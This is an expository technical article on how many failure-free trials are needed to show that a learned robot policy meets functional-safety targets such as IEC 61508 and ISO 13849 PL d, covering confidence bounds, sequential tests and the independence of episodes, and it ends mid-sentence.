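# Demonstrating rare dangerous-failure rates for learned robot policies

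## Dangerous failures, target rates and units of exposure

Machinery that can hurt people has safety functions. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks the beam, and a scanner slows a driverless truck when someone walks into its path. International standards limit the rate at which such a function may fail dangerously, often to below one in a million per hour.

Some robots now run on learned policies, which are controllers, usually neural networks, that engineers train from data to turn sensor readings and instructions into robot motion. A learned policy's behaviour isn't written down rule by rule and can't be checked by reading the network's weights, so most of the evidence about its safety has to come from trials on real robots, in simulation or in service. Statistics and reliability engineering address how many trials are needed to show a dangerous-failure rate as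 low as the standards specify, and what else must be true for those trials to count. Assessors of critical software have worked on these questions since at least the early 1990s.

For example, a wheeled mobile manipulator (a robot arm on a driven base) moves boxes in a warehouse where people also work. It attempts one task a minute, or sixty an hour. Each attempt, from start to finish, is called an episode (robotics papers also use "rollout" or "trial"). The robot must stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

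### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

Robot-learning papers usually report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task. Safety assessment requires counting dangerous failures, which are failures that can injure a person, whether or not the robot completes its task. If the warehouse robot drops a box on an empty stretch of floor, it has failed at its task without harming anyone. A dangerous failure can occur in a successful episode, for example when the robot puts a box on the right shelf after swinging its arm through the space where a worker's head had been a second earlier, missing the worker only by luck.

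In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) distinguish prediction faults from dangerous failures in a system that predicts where a nearby person will move so that a robot arm can stop in time. A prediction fault occurs when at least one of the person's joints ends up outside the predicted region. A dangerous failure occurs when the arm touches the person even though the system had judged the motion safe. The team found 436 prediction faults in recorded human motion. They then replayed such faults 2.65 × 10¹¹ times at random positions around a simulated robot and counted four dangerous failures. They calculate the hourly rate of dangerous failures by multiplying the number of safety checks per hour (900,000, or one every four milliseconds) by the probability of a prediction fault and the probability that a fault leads to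 contact.

The multiplication works because, in their system, contact with a person implies an earlier prediction fault. Danger does not similarly imply a failed task, since a robot can endanger someone while completing its task. Scaling down from a success rate, however high, therefore cannot give a rate of injury.

A tester also has to decide which events count as dangerous. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a chemical plant where a sensor reports a temperature spike and the safety function fails to open a relief valve, even though the temperature never rose. The same question arises when a robot swings its arm wildly in an empty aisle. Counting the swing gives a higher, more cautious estimate of the dangerous-failure rate, but a tester who leaves it out needs to know how often people are in the aisle.

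### The target rates

Most of the targets come from two standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 13849-1 covers machine control systems and uses performance levels (PL), from a to e. Each grade corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table below combines the ISO ranges listed in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* with the IEC ranges for functions in frequent or continuous use, taken from Lundteigen's university compendium *Functional Safety* (2026). The last column assumes uninterrupted operation at the highest failure rate the grade allows.

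| PFH_D (dangerous failures per hour) | PL | SIL | Mean time between dangerous failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 1.1 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 11,400 years |

At exactly 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, one machine running continuously would average about one dangerous failure a century, while a thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would average four a year.

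According to the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the lower limits restrict what anyone may claim. The standard accepts no claim of a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lower limit for SIL 4. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, reports that ISO now writes PFH without the subscript and calls it the "average frequency" of dangerous failures. The change has no technical effect, and engineers still use the older symbol.

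IEC 61508 has a second scale for safety functions that must act less than once a year on average. Each occasion on which such a function must act to prevent harm is called a demand, and the standard limits the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). The PFD must be below 10⁻¹ for SIL 1, and the limit falls tenfold with each further level, to 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4. Multiplying the PFD by the number of demands per year gives the yearly frequency of hazardous events. In Lundteigen's example, a function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ faces one demand a year, so a hazardous event occurs once in 200 years on average.

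The per-demand and hourly scales roughly agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that fails on one demand in a hundred lets through about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ events per hour, close to the SIL 2 limit in the table. At ten demands an hour, the same function would let one through every ten hours on average. A failure probability per demand therefore means little without the demand rate. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions that face more than one demand a year, which avoids this problem. A robot that works among people all day belongs on the hourly scale in any case.

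The hourly unit also suits software better. IEC 61508 defines PFD as unavailability, the chance that the function is out of service when a demand comes. Software that is running but computes the wrong answer still counts as available, so on a strict reading its PFD can be zero however often it errs, according to the chapter on modes of operation. The hourly figure, PFH_D, does not have this problem. If failures follow a Poisson process (they arrive independently and at a constant average rate), PFH_D equals that rate.

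### Calculated hardware, managed software

Both scales grade safety functions. Lundteigen stresses that a SIL belongs to a specific function, never to a system. "This robot is SIL 2" is therefore at best shorthand for a claim about a function such as the protective stop, which includes everything from the sensor that detects a person to the brake that halts the arm.

Engineers usually calculate the failure rate of such a function rather than observe it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the ISO 13849-1 procedure. The designer chooses a single-channel or redundant architecture and estimates each channel's mean time to dangerous failure from data on its parts, such as the number of switching cycles a relay contact survives. The designer also estimates the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics catch and the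 risk that a single cause disables both channels. The architecture and these estimates together yield PFH_D.

In an emergency-stop example from Siemens, the safety controller contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its input module 1 × 10⁻⁹ and its output module 2 × 10⁻⁹. The part of the function that evaluates signals therefore has a total rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in 200 million hours. This figure comes from component data and a model of how the components combine. So do the more elaborate calculations in ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026), which derives PFH from Markov models of one-channel and two-channel systems.

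The method suits parts that wear out or break at random, which software does not do. IEC 61508 divides failures into random failures, which occur only in hardware, and systematic failures, which occur in both hardware and software. Every software failure is therefore systematic by definition. The standard prescribes working practices to address systematic failures, with more of them at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). In a table that Lundteigen reproduces, it highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every SIL, but highly recommends static analysis of error-prone code only at SIL 3 and 4. ISO 13849-1 takes a similar approach, for which DGUV lists a mandatory plan against systematic failures and a staged sequence of reviews and tests for software. Neither approach produces a measured failure rate for the code.

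### Whether a numerical target applies to software

IEC 61508 gives software the SIL of the function it serves, and extends that SIL to any other code that developers cannot cleanly separate from it. The standard then calls for development methods, but not for a demonstration that the software meets the corresponding failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood regard this as a gap. Suppose the protective stop must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and software decides when to stop. If the software alone failed dangerously more often than that, the stop would miss its target however good the hardware was. The software therefore has its own reliability requirement, at least as strict as the function's, even if nobody has written it down. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had demonstrated the rate to assessors. They thought the practice should be routine,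 even though their own table shows that a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence requires three million failure-free hours.

A familiar reply holds that statistics has no business with systematic failures, because a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* grants the premise and rejects the conclusion: the program may be deterministic, but the process that presents its inputs is often random. A neural network illustrates this well. Many networks give the same command whenever they receive the same image. A worker happens to crouch behind a half-empty pallet, the camera delivers an image that the network misreads, and the arm moves. Such moments come at some average frequency, and so do the failures. (Some learned policies also draw their actions partly at random, which only strengthens the point.)

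The objections to a numerical target for learned policies in particular are harder to dismiss. Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508 (2010) as not permitting artificial intelligence. A trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, so reviewers have no explicit text to check for correctness. They cannot inspect the network for design faults as they would inspect code, and it is too opaque to verify fully. It may also behave unexpectedly when a safety system should be most predictable. On this view, a failure rate is irrelevant because the methods meant to prevent systematic faults cannot be applied. Only part of this objection has an answer. A tester can tell whether a robot arm endangered a person without a full specification of the task, so dangerous failures can be counted even where "correct behaviour" is vague.

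The standards also require more than a low failure rate. Thumm and colleagues bound their system's dangerous-failure rate at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside the range of PL d, but they describe the result as "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture, diagnostics, protection against common causes, and measures against systematic faults. Their system has a single channel and no redundant hardware.

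Ding and colleagues build a certified chain of sensors and controllers around a walking humanoid robot. They can account for every link before the one inside the robot, where a control policy has to keep the machine balanced while it stops. They cannot establish an architecture class, diagnostic coverage or PFH_D for that link, so they cannot establish a PL. Cutting the power would not solve the problem, because the humanoid would fall over. A wheeled robot can usually come to rest without power, but the calculation for its policy would lack the same inputs.

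Ladkin and Littlewood warn that a failure rate from past operation carries over to future use only if the distribution of inputs is identical. A failure rate therefore describes a policy under a particular operating profile, which is the distribution of tasks, people, objects and surroundings that the robot meets in use.

These objections show that a measured rate cannot by itself certify a learned policy, but the rate still matters. Lundteigen notes that functional safety covers control functions that run continuously in normal operation if safety depends on them. A policy that moves a heavy arm among people, with no other system to stop the arm, is such a function. It will endanger people at some rate in a given warehouse. Ladkin and Littlewood's argument therefore holds in a reduced form. The policy, alone or together with a separate protective function, has to meet the target rate, and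 the other requirements still apply.

### What the current standards require

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. In September 2026 the European Union listed the new edition as harmonised, so a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes the main change for numerical targets. The 2011 edition required PL d with a redundant architecture for all safety functions. Part 2 of the new edition lists safety functions individually and gives each a default. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and the limit on reduced speed, and PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. A designer may depart from the default after a more extensive risk assessment.

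Part 1 divides robots into two classes. Class I covers robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kg that cannot exceed a speed of 250 mm/s or a force of 50 N, and their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All other robots are in Class II. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, expect most robots on moving bases to be in Class II, because the base counts towards the mass. Class II safety functions need PL d or SIL 2, with either the redundancy required by the old edition or, as a new alternative, a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷.

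*The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, relates the new figure to hardware. A single channel with diagnostics reaches it if the mean time to dangerous failure is 62 years and the diagnostics catch 90% of dangerous failures. The author had objected to mandatory redundancy, partly on the grounds that systematic failures are a greater concern than random hardware failures in complex technology. A chip maker has an interest in that conclusion, but the observation is fair. It is also an argument against the new figure, which is calculated from random hardware failures.

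No comparable number exists for learned components. DGUV reports that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), discusses how to derive acceptance criteria for AI in safety functions, but according to the certification company Nemko it does not map AI systems to quantitative SILs. A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. The British standards body BSI describes its scope as covering both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Comments on the committee draft of its third part, on examples of application, closed in April 2026. For now, a developer who wants a numerical target for a learned policy has to borrow one from the safety functions.

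### The warehouse robot's target in other units

The warehouse robot's target is such a loan. Its arm rides on a driven base, which puts it in Class II, and the upper limit of PL d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At 60 episodes an hour this comes to

10⁻⁶ ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per episode,

or one dangerous failure in 60 million episodes. (The exact probability for an episode of length t at hourly rate λ is 1 − e^(−λt); at rates this low it is indistinguishable from λt.) A policy that completed 99 tasks out of 100 would fail at 600,000 tasks for every dangerous failure that the target permits.

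The per-episode limit depends on how fast the robot works. If a faster policy finishes each task in half a minute, the robot runs 120 episodes an hour and the limit halves to 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ per episode, although the workers' risk per hour is the same.

The limit per episode depends even more on how often people are near. Suppose that someone comes within reach of the arm in three of the sixty episodes in an hour, and that nobody can be harmed in the others. The whole hourly allowance is then divided among those three, at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ each. This limit is twenty times looser, but an hour of testing now yields only three relevant episodes instead of sixty. The bound that Thumm and colleagues report also assumes a level of exposure. In their simulation, a person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. At a site where people spent twice as long there, the rate would probably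 be about twice as high.

The same target can also be stated as a limit on failures per demand. If a person steps into the arm's path twice an hour and a separate stop must act each time, the stop may fail at most once in two million demands. A rate per episode or per demand can therefore be compared with the hourly target only if the tester also states how many episodes or demands occur per hour, and how many of the episodes put a person within reach.

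## How many failure-free trials bound a failure rate

A month of observation without a dangerous failure would be weak evidence that the warehouse robot meets its target. A robot with ten times the target rate, or 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, would have a more than 99% chance of completing those 720 hours without one. A failure-free record is good evidence only if it is long enough that a robot above the target rate would probably have failed during it. In a zero-failure test, the tester chooses such a length beforehand and passes the robot only if no dangerous failure occurs.

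### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure in one episode, and assume that the episodes are independent and representative of service, which is a good deal to assume. One episode goes by without a dangerous failure with probability 1 − p, and n episodes in a row do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester decides how large a chance α to accept of passing a robot whose failure probability is really p. Setting

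(1 − p)ⁿ = α

and taking logarithms gives

n = ln α ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the test needs about 3.0/p episodes. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6/p. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule is only slightly too cautious even for large p. At p = 0.1, it gives 30 trials, while the exact formula gives 29.

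Hours work the same way. If dangerous failures follow a Poisson process with rate λ, then T hours contain none with probability e^(−λT), and setting this equal to α gives

T = ln(1/α) ÷ λ.

At the warehouse robot's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the 95% test takes 3.0 million failure-free hours, or 180 million one-minute episodes. One robot running without pause would need 342 years. A hundred would need 3.4 years, or 7.5 years if each worked 4,000 hours a year. The same formula gives the 275 million failure-free miles that people often quote for self-driving cars.

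Test time grows slowly with confidence, because it depends on α only through its logarithm. Going from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the accepted risk of a wrong pass to a fifth and lengthens the test by about half, to 4.6 million hours. A tenfold lower target failure rate, by contrast, takes ten times as long to demonstrate.

A tester who controls the robot's surroundings can save some of this time. If only three of the sixty episodes in an hour put someone within reach of the arm, 3.0 million hours contain nine million such episodes. A test site that puts a person-sized dummy within reach in every episode would run nine million in 150,000 hours, or 17 robot-years. This saving is valid only if the staged encounters are at least as hazardous as those in the warehouse.

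### Hours for each performance and integrity level

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7, which covers existing software and its service record, gives guidance on this calculation. It treats software execution as a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, engineers have developed this model for over forty years and used it successfully on the protection systems of British nuclear power plants.

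Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, finds that the annex covers much less than a basic statistics course, and too little for a non-expert to apply the method correctly. In slides from February 2016, Ladkin also objects that the annex confuses the Poisson process with the Bernoulli process, which counts individual trials, and that it had not changed since the 1997 edition. For rates this low, the confusion hardly affects the arithmetic, since both models give ln(1/α) divided by the rate. It matters more when an assessor has to decide what counts as a trial.

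Ladkin's tables, part of a project to amend or replace the annex, give the amount of failure-free operation each SIL requires at the highest failure rate it allows. His hourly figures match the SIL entries below. The figures for the performance levels come from the same formula, and the last column assumes uninterrupted operation.

| PL | SIL | Upper limit (per hour) | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | One robot, 95% |
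|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| c | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 342 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 years |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 years |

A company with a hundred robots could collect the hours for PL b in about four months. PL d would take 3.4 years, and the company would probably replace the policy several times in that period. PL e would take 34 years.

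The numbers are much smaller for functions that act only on demand. At 95% confidence, Ladkin gives 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A test rig can present 30,000 demands to a shutdown system in a reasonable time, which helps to explain why the method became established in nuclear protection. The warehouse robot's target is a failure rate per hour, so these smaller numbers don't apply to it.

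### What the confidence level means

A 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. Whatever a robot's true failure rate, a tester who follows the procedure will state a bound that holds in at least 95% of tests over the long run. This does not mean that a particular robot which has passed is 95% likely to meet its target. Ladkin explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question, and many engineers read it that way, but that reading is too strong.

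In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 policies and a target of at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Of these policies, 990 have a rate just above the target and ten have a rate of 10⁻⁷. Each policy runs for 3.0 million hours and passes if it has no dangerous failures. About 50 of the 990 pass by luck, which is the 5% that the tester agreed to accept, and about seven of the ten good policies pass. A policy that has passed therefore has only about a 13% probability of meeting the target. This probability is low because only 1% of the candidates met the target to begin with, and the test doesn't measure that share.

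To state the probability that a particular robot's failure rate is below some bound, an assessor has to say how probable each rate was before the test. If every rate was equally probable, the probability that the rate is below 3.0/T is 95%, which may be why people so often confuse this probability with a 95% confidence level. But nobody who has worked with robots believes that every rate is exactly equally probable before the test.

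The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A robot with 3.0 million failure-free hours may have a true rate of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, and the record can't show which. The remaining 5% accounts only for chance in which episodes occurred, not for dangerous failures that the observers missed or for differences between the test site and the warehouse.

### When failures occur

A test can also allow some failures, at the price of more hours. If the expected number of failures in the test is m = λT, a Poisson process produces at most k of them with probability

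e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!).

Setting this equal to α and solving for m gives the multiplier that replaces 3.0. At 95% confidence, it is 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The table applies these figures to the warehouse robot's target. Its last two columns give the probability that a robot passes if its true failure rate is half or a tenth of the limit.

| Dangerous failures allowed | Hours of testing, 95% | Robot-years | Passes at half the limit | Passes at a tenth of the limit |
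|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 342 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 542 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 719 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 885 | 46% | 99% |

Testers who count episodes can use Clopper–Pearson limits, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n episodes, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

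where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. In words, it is the failure probability at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a chance of only α. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit becomes 1 − α^(1/n), the zero-failure bound again. With one failure in 50 episodes the observed rate is 2%, and the upper 95% limit is 9.1%.

Statisticians call these limits exact because they hold at least as often as the stated confidence level for every true value of p. They usually hold somewhat more often than that, because failures come in whole numbers. Software packages tend to report a two-sided interval by default, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. For 50 episodes without a failure, this raises the upper limit from 5.8% to 7.1%. A safety target sets only a maximum failure rate, so the one-sided limit is the relevant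 one.

The tester has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test begins. Suppose the manufacturer would respond to one dangerous failure in the first 3.0 million hours by extending the test to 4.7 million and claiming the second row of the table. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%. If the manufacturer would extend once more, to 6.3 million hours, the probability rises to 9.4%.

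After a dangerous failure, the manufacturer is more likely to retrain the policy than to keep using it unchanged. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats software changed in this way as a new item, not a repaired one. Test hours from before the change then no longer count, at least in this kind of test.

### How often a safe robot fails the test

A robot with half the permitted failure rate meets the standard, yet it fails the zero-failure test 78% of the time. Even a robot with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about one time in four. This happens because the tester chose the test's length only to keep unsafe robots from passing. The test is long enough that a robot at the limit would average 3.0 failures, so a robot at half the limit averages 1.5 and usually has at least one.

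A manufacturer who wants a 90% chance of passing a failure-free test needs a policy whose true failure rate is 28 times lower than the limit. If the policy isn't that good, the manufacturer can run a longer test that allows some failures. To give a policy at half the limit about an 80% chance of passing, the test has to run for 19.4 million hours, or 2,220 robot-years, and allow up to twelve dangerous failures. Few manufacturers would propose such a test, and no safety authority should accept it if real people would be within reach of the arm.

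A successful demonstration therefore takes at least 3.0 million hours, and a company that budgets for exactly that many is relying on its robot failing far less often than the target rate.

### Trial counts in robot learning

Robot-learning laboratories run far fewer trials. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) used one of the more careful protocols to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. For each task, policy and condition, the team ran 50 episodes on real robots and usually 200 in simulation. It ran the real trials blind and in random order, and used image overlays to match the starting positions of objects.

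Fifty episodes without a dangerous event would bound the probability at 5.8% per episode. At 60 episodes an hour, that is about 3.5 dangerous failures per hour, more than a million times the warehouse robot's target. TRI's *pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports a total of 1,800 real episodes and over 47,000 simulated ones. If all 1,800 had involved a single policy and none had been dangerous, the bound would be 0.1 per hour, still 100,000 times the target. Under the same assumptions, 47,000 episodes would give a bound about 3,800 times the target, even if each simulated episode counted as a real one.

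None of this is a fault in the study, which was meant to find out which training method works better. The team made the tasks hard enough to bring success rates to around 50%, where differences between methods show up most clearly, and warns that the absolute rates depend heavily on task difficulty. The study also recorded success and progress, not danger. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 episodes. Those episodes count as failures in the study, though the robot would have posed almost no danger to a person standing next to it.

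Most published work uses even fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands, 89 of which report experiments on real hardware. Nineteen of those 89 never give the number of trials. Among papers that give a count for each task and condition, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% per episode for 10 trials and 18% for 15. Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real trials for each reported success rate, enough to keep the margin of error within ten percentage points. A hundred trials without a failure would lower the bound to 3.0%.

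He recommends the Wilson interval for the margins, an approximation that works well for success rates in the middle of the range but is less suitable for a zero-failure test. With no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 2.7/n, a little below the exact 3.0/n. A tester who relied on it would stop the warehouse test at 2.7 million hours and would have a 6.7% chance of passing a robot whose failure rate was exactly the maximum allowed.

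Automation speeds up testing, but not enough to make 180 million episodes practical. Abuelsamen reports that AutoEval, an automated test station for a small robot arm, completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with only three human interventions. At that pace, one station would need about 580 years to run 180 million episodes.

### Sequential tests and graded scores

Researchers can compare policies with fewer trials by using a sequential test, in which the evaluator examines the results after every trial and stops as soon as they suffice for a decision. Unlike the manufacturer's improvised extension above, the test accounts for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents such a test, STEP, for trials scored only as success or failure. STEP came close to the theoretical minimum number of trials, although one comparison in the paper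 still needed about ten times as many as robotics papers normally report.

Their later method, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts graded scores, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The evaluator runs the old and the new policy side by side and gives each run a score between 0 and 1. A running total of the evidence starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator multiplies it by

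1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets from the earlier pairs. Once the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better.

If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and only success (1) and failure (0) scored, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5. Eight such pairs in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. Pairs with equal scores do not change the total.

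Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to the TRI team's data on five simulated and five real tasks. Using only success or failure, the tests needed 25 to 35% fewer simulated episodes and 16 to 25% fewer real ones than the fixed batches. With graded scores, they needed about 70% fewer simulated episodes and about 45% fewer real ones. On a simulated fruit-sorting task, the test distinguished the two policies after 77 runs of each using only success or failure, and after 18 using graded scores. On the real apple-cutting task, the team's 50 runs per policy were too few for the test to reach a decision from success or failure alone, but with graded scores it reached one after 29. On two of the ten tasks, the tests reached no decision with either kind of score.

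These savings don't carry over to a safety demonstration, because no stopping rule can shorten the 3.0 million hours. Suppose a rule accepts the robot once it has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit λ has probability e^(−λT) of running that long without one, so the rule wrongly accepts such a robot at least that often. To keep this error at 5%, T must be at least 3.0/λ, which is already the length of the zero-failure test.

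A comparison between two policies can end early if one is much better, because it will win pair after pair. Safety testing can't be shortened this way. Even a perfectly safe robot accumulates only one failure-free hour per hour of testing, and a robot with ten times the target failure rate also gets through nearly every hour without failing.

Sequential methods are still useful after a failure. A tester can keep a running total that weighs the evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁷ against the evidence for the limit of 10⁻⁶, again with a threshold of 20. Failure-free hours raise the total slowly, and each dangerous failure divides it by ten. With no failures, the total reaches the threshold after 3.3 million hours, about 11% later than the fixed test, and each failure adds a further 2.6 million. The tester can continue after any number of failures without raising the 5% error rate. For a manufacturer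 who is unsure how good the policy is, this seems better than the fixed test, although it takes longer when no failures occur.

Comparing two policies for danger rather than success is also slow. In the method of Snyder and colleagues, pairs with equal scores contribute nothing, and nearly all pairs are equal if the score records only dangerous failures. One pair can at most double the total, even with the largest permitted weight, so the worse policy must fail dangerously at least five times before the total reaches 20. If that policy fails at the target rate, five failures take five million hours on average, and the other policy has to run for just as long.

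A graded score, such as how close the arm came to a person in each episode, would show fairly soon which of two policies keeps the greater distance on average. The target, however, limits how often that distance falls to zero. Two policies with the same average clearance may differ a thousandfold in contact rate if one keeps a steady distance and the other usually stays far away but occasionally comes very close. To estimate the contact rate from clearances, the tester needs a model of the rarest and closest approaches, and a short test contains very few of them.

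## Conditions under which trials count as evidence

A tester can collect more than enough failure-free hours and still have no valid bound. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on a real-time operating system and has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours in which the relevant function never failed. They reject the SIL 3 claim, although SIL 3 requires only 46 million failure-free hours even at 99% confidence.

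Ladkin and Littlewood argue that successive hours of an operating system's running aren't separate trials, because the system keeps information in memory from one moment to the next. The only plausible trial is a whole run from boot-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system received in between, with its timing. Such a sequence almost never occurs twice. They also see no practical way to show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. Rebooting doesn't necessarily make the runs independent either. The Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uninitialised at boot-up, as a seed for random numbers, so a trace of one run survives into the next.

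The bound requires only that past and future inputs are random draws from the same distribution, so their requirement that exactly the logged inputs occur again is too strict. Pollsters can likewise predict the votes of people they did not question. The client still has to show that the distribution is the same, and a log of past inputs is not enough by itself to show this.

For a robot, most of Ladkin and Littlewood's prerequisites come down to four assumptions: episodes are independent of one another, the tester draws the test conditions from the operating profile, no dangerous failure goes undetected, and the system stays the same during the test and afterwards. Ladkin and Littlewood also require deterministic software. This rules out policies that choose actions partly at random, but such randomness does not invalidate the count if the probability of failure stays constant.

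### Independent episodes

Protection software in a nuclear plant can return to a fixed initial state after each demand, but a robot also has to reset the physical scene. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm move a cube into a tray and back without a person resetting anything. The policy for placing the cube succeeded on its first attempt when it ran alone, but failed all five times in the loop because each episode began wherever the previous one had left the arm. Sending the arm to a home position between episodes fixed this.

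Failures can also cluster for reasons that resetting between trials does not remove. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several from earlier research on software. Inputs that cause failure are often close together, so a system that encounters one tends to encounter more. In the warehouse, low sun through a loading door might blind the same camera for twenty minutes. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions can become steadily more demanding, as they might before a holiday.

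In robot tests, results have clustered by operator, by robot and by session. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test service with ten robots, where the team had three kinds of tester try the same two tasks. Newcomers produced unstable results. The policies' developers got higher success rates than the other testers because they noticed where a box was easiest to handle and kept putting it there. The team had seen the measured success rate swing between 0% and 100% with the same model, task and props.

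*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which describes tests on a farm of low-cost arms, reports that one test cell's front camera was misaligned for every policy but one, and that a carton and some velcro wore down during testing. Each task ran on a single cell, so nobody can separate the policy's performance from the cell's.

Success rates in simulation can vary more between repeated rounds than they would if episodes were independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports eleven rounds of the same 324 simulated episodes, run with byte-identical code, in which success rates spread over 14.5 percentage points. Independent episodes would have given a spread of about nine points. The paper reports no trend over time and gives no cause.

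Statisticians measure such clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the episodes within a session are independent and 1 if they all turn out alike. For n episodes in sessions of m each, the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information, is

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a policy completes 1,000 episodes without failure in 20 sessions of 50, and the within-session correlation is 0.1, dividing 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 gives about 170 effective trials. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3.0/170, or 1.8% per episode, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials.

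When failures are rare, the divisor is roughly one failure plus the average number of others in its session. If one episode fails, each of the other 49 in its session fails with a probability of about 0.1, which gives 4.9 others on average. The formula was designed for averages and is only approximate for a count of zero, but it is close here. In the worst pattern with this correlation, about 14% of sessions are bad, with an 11% failure probability per episode, and the rest have no failures. Twenty sessions in a row then avoid the bad kind about 5% of the time, and the bound is 1.6%.

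The same 1,000 episodes are worth more if the tester spreads them over more sessions:

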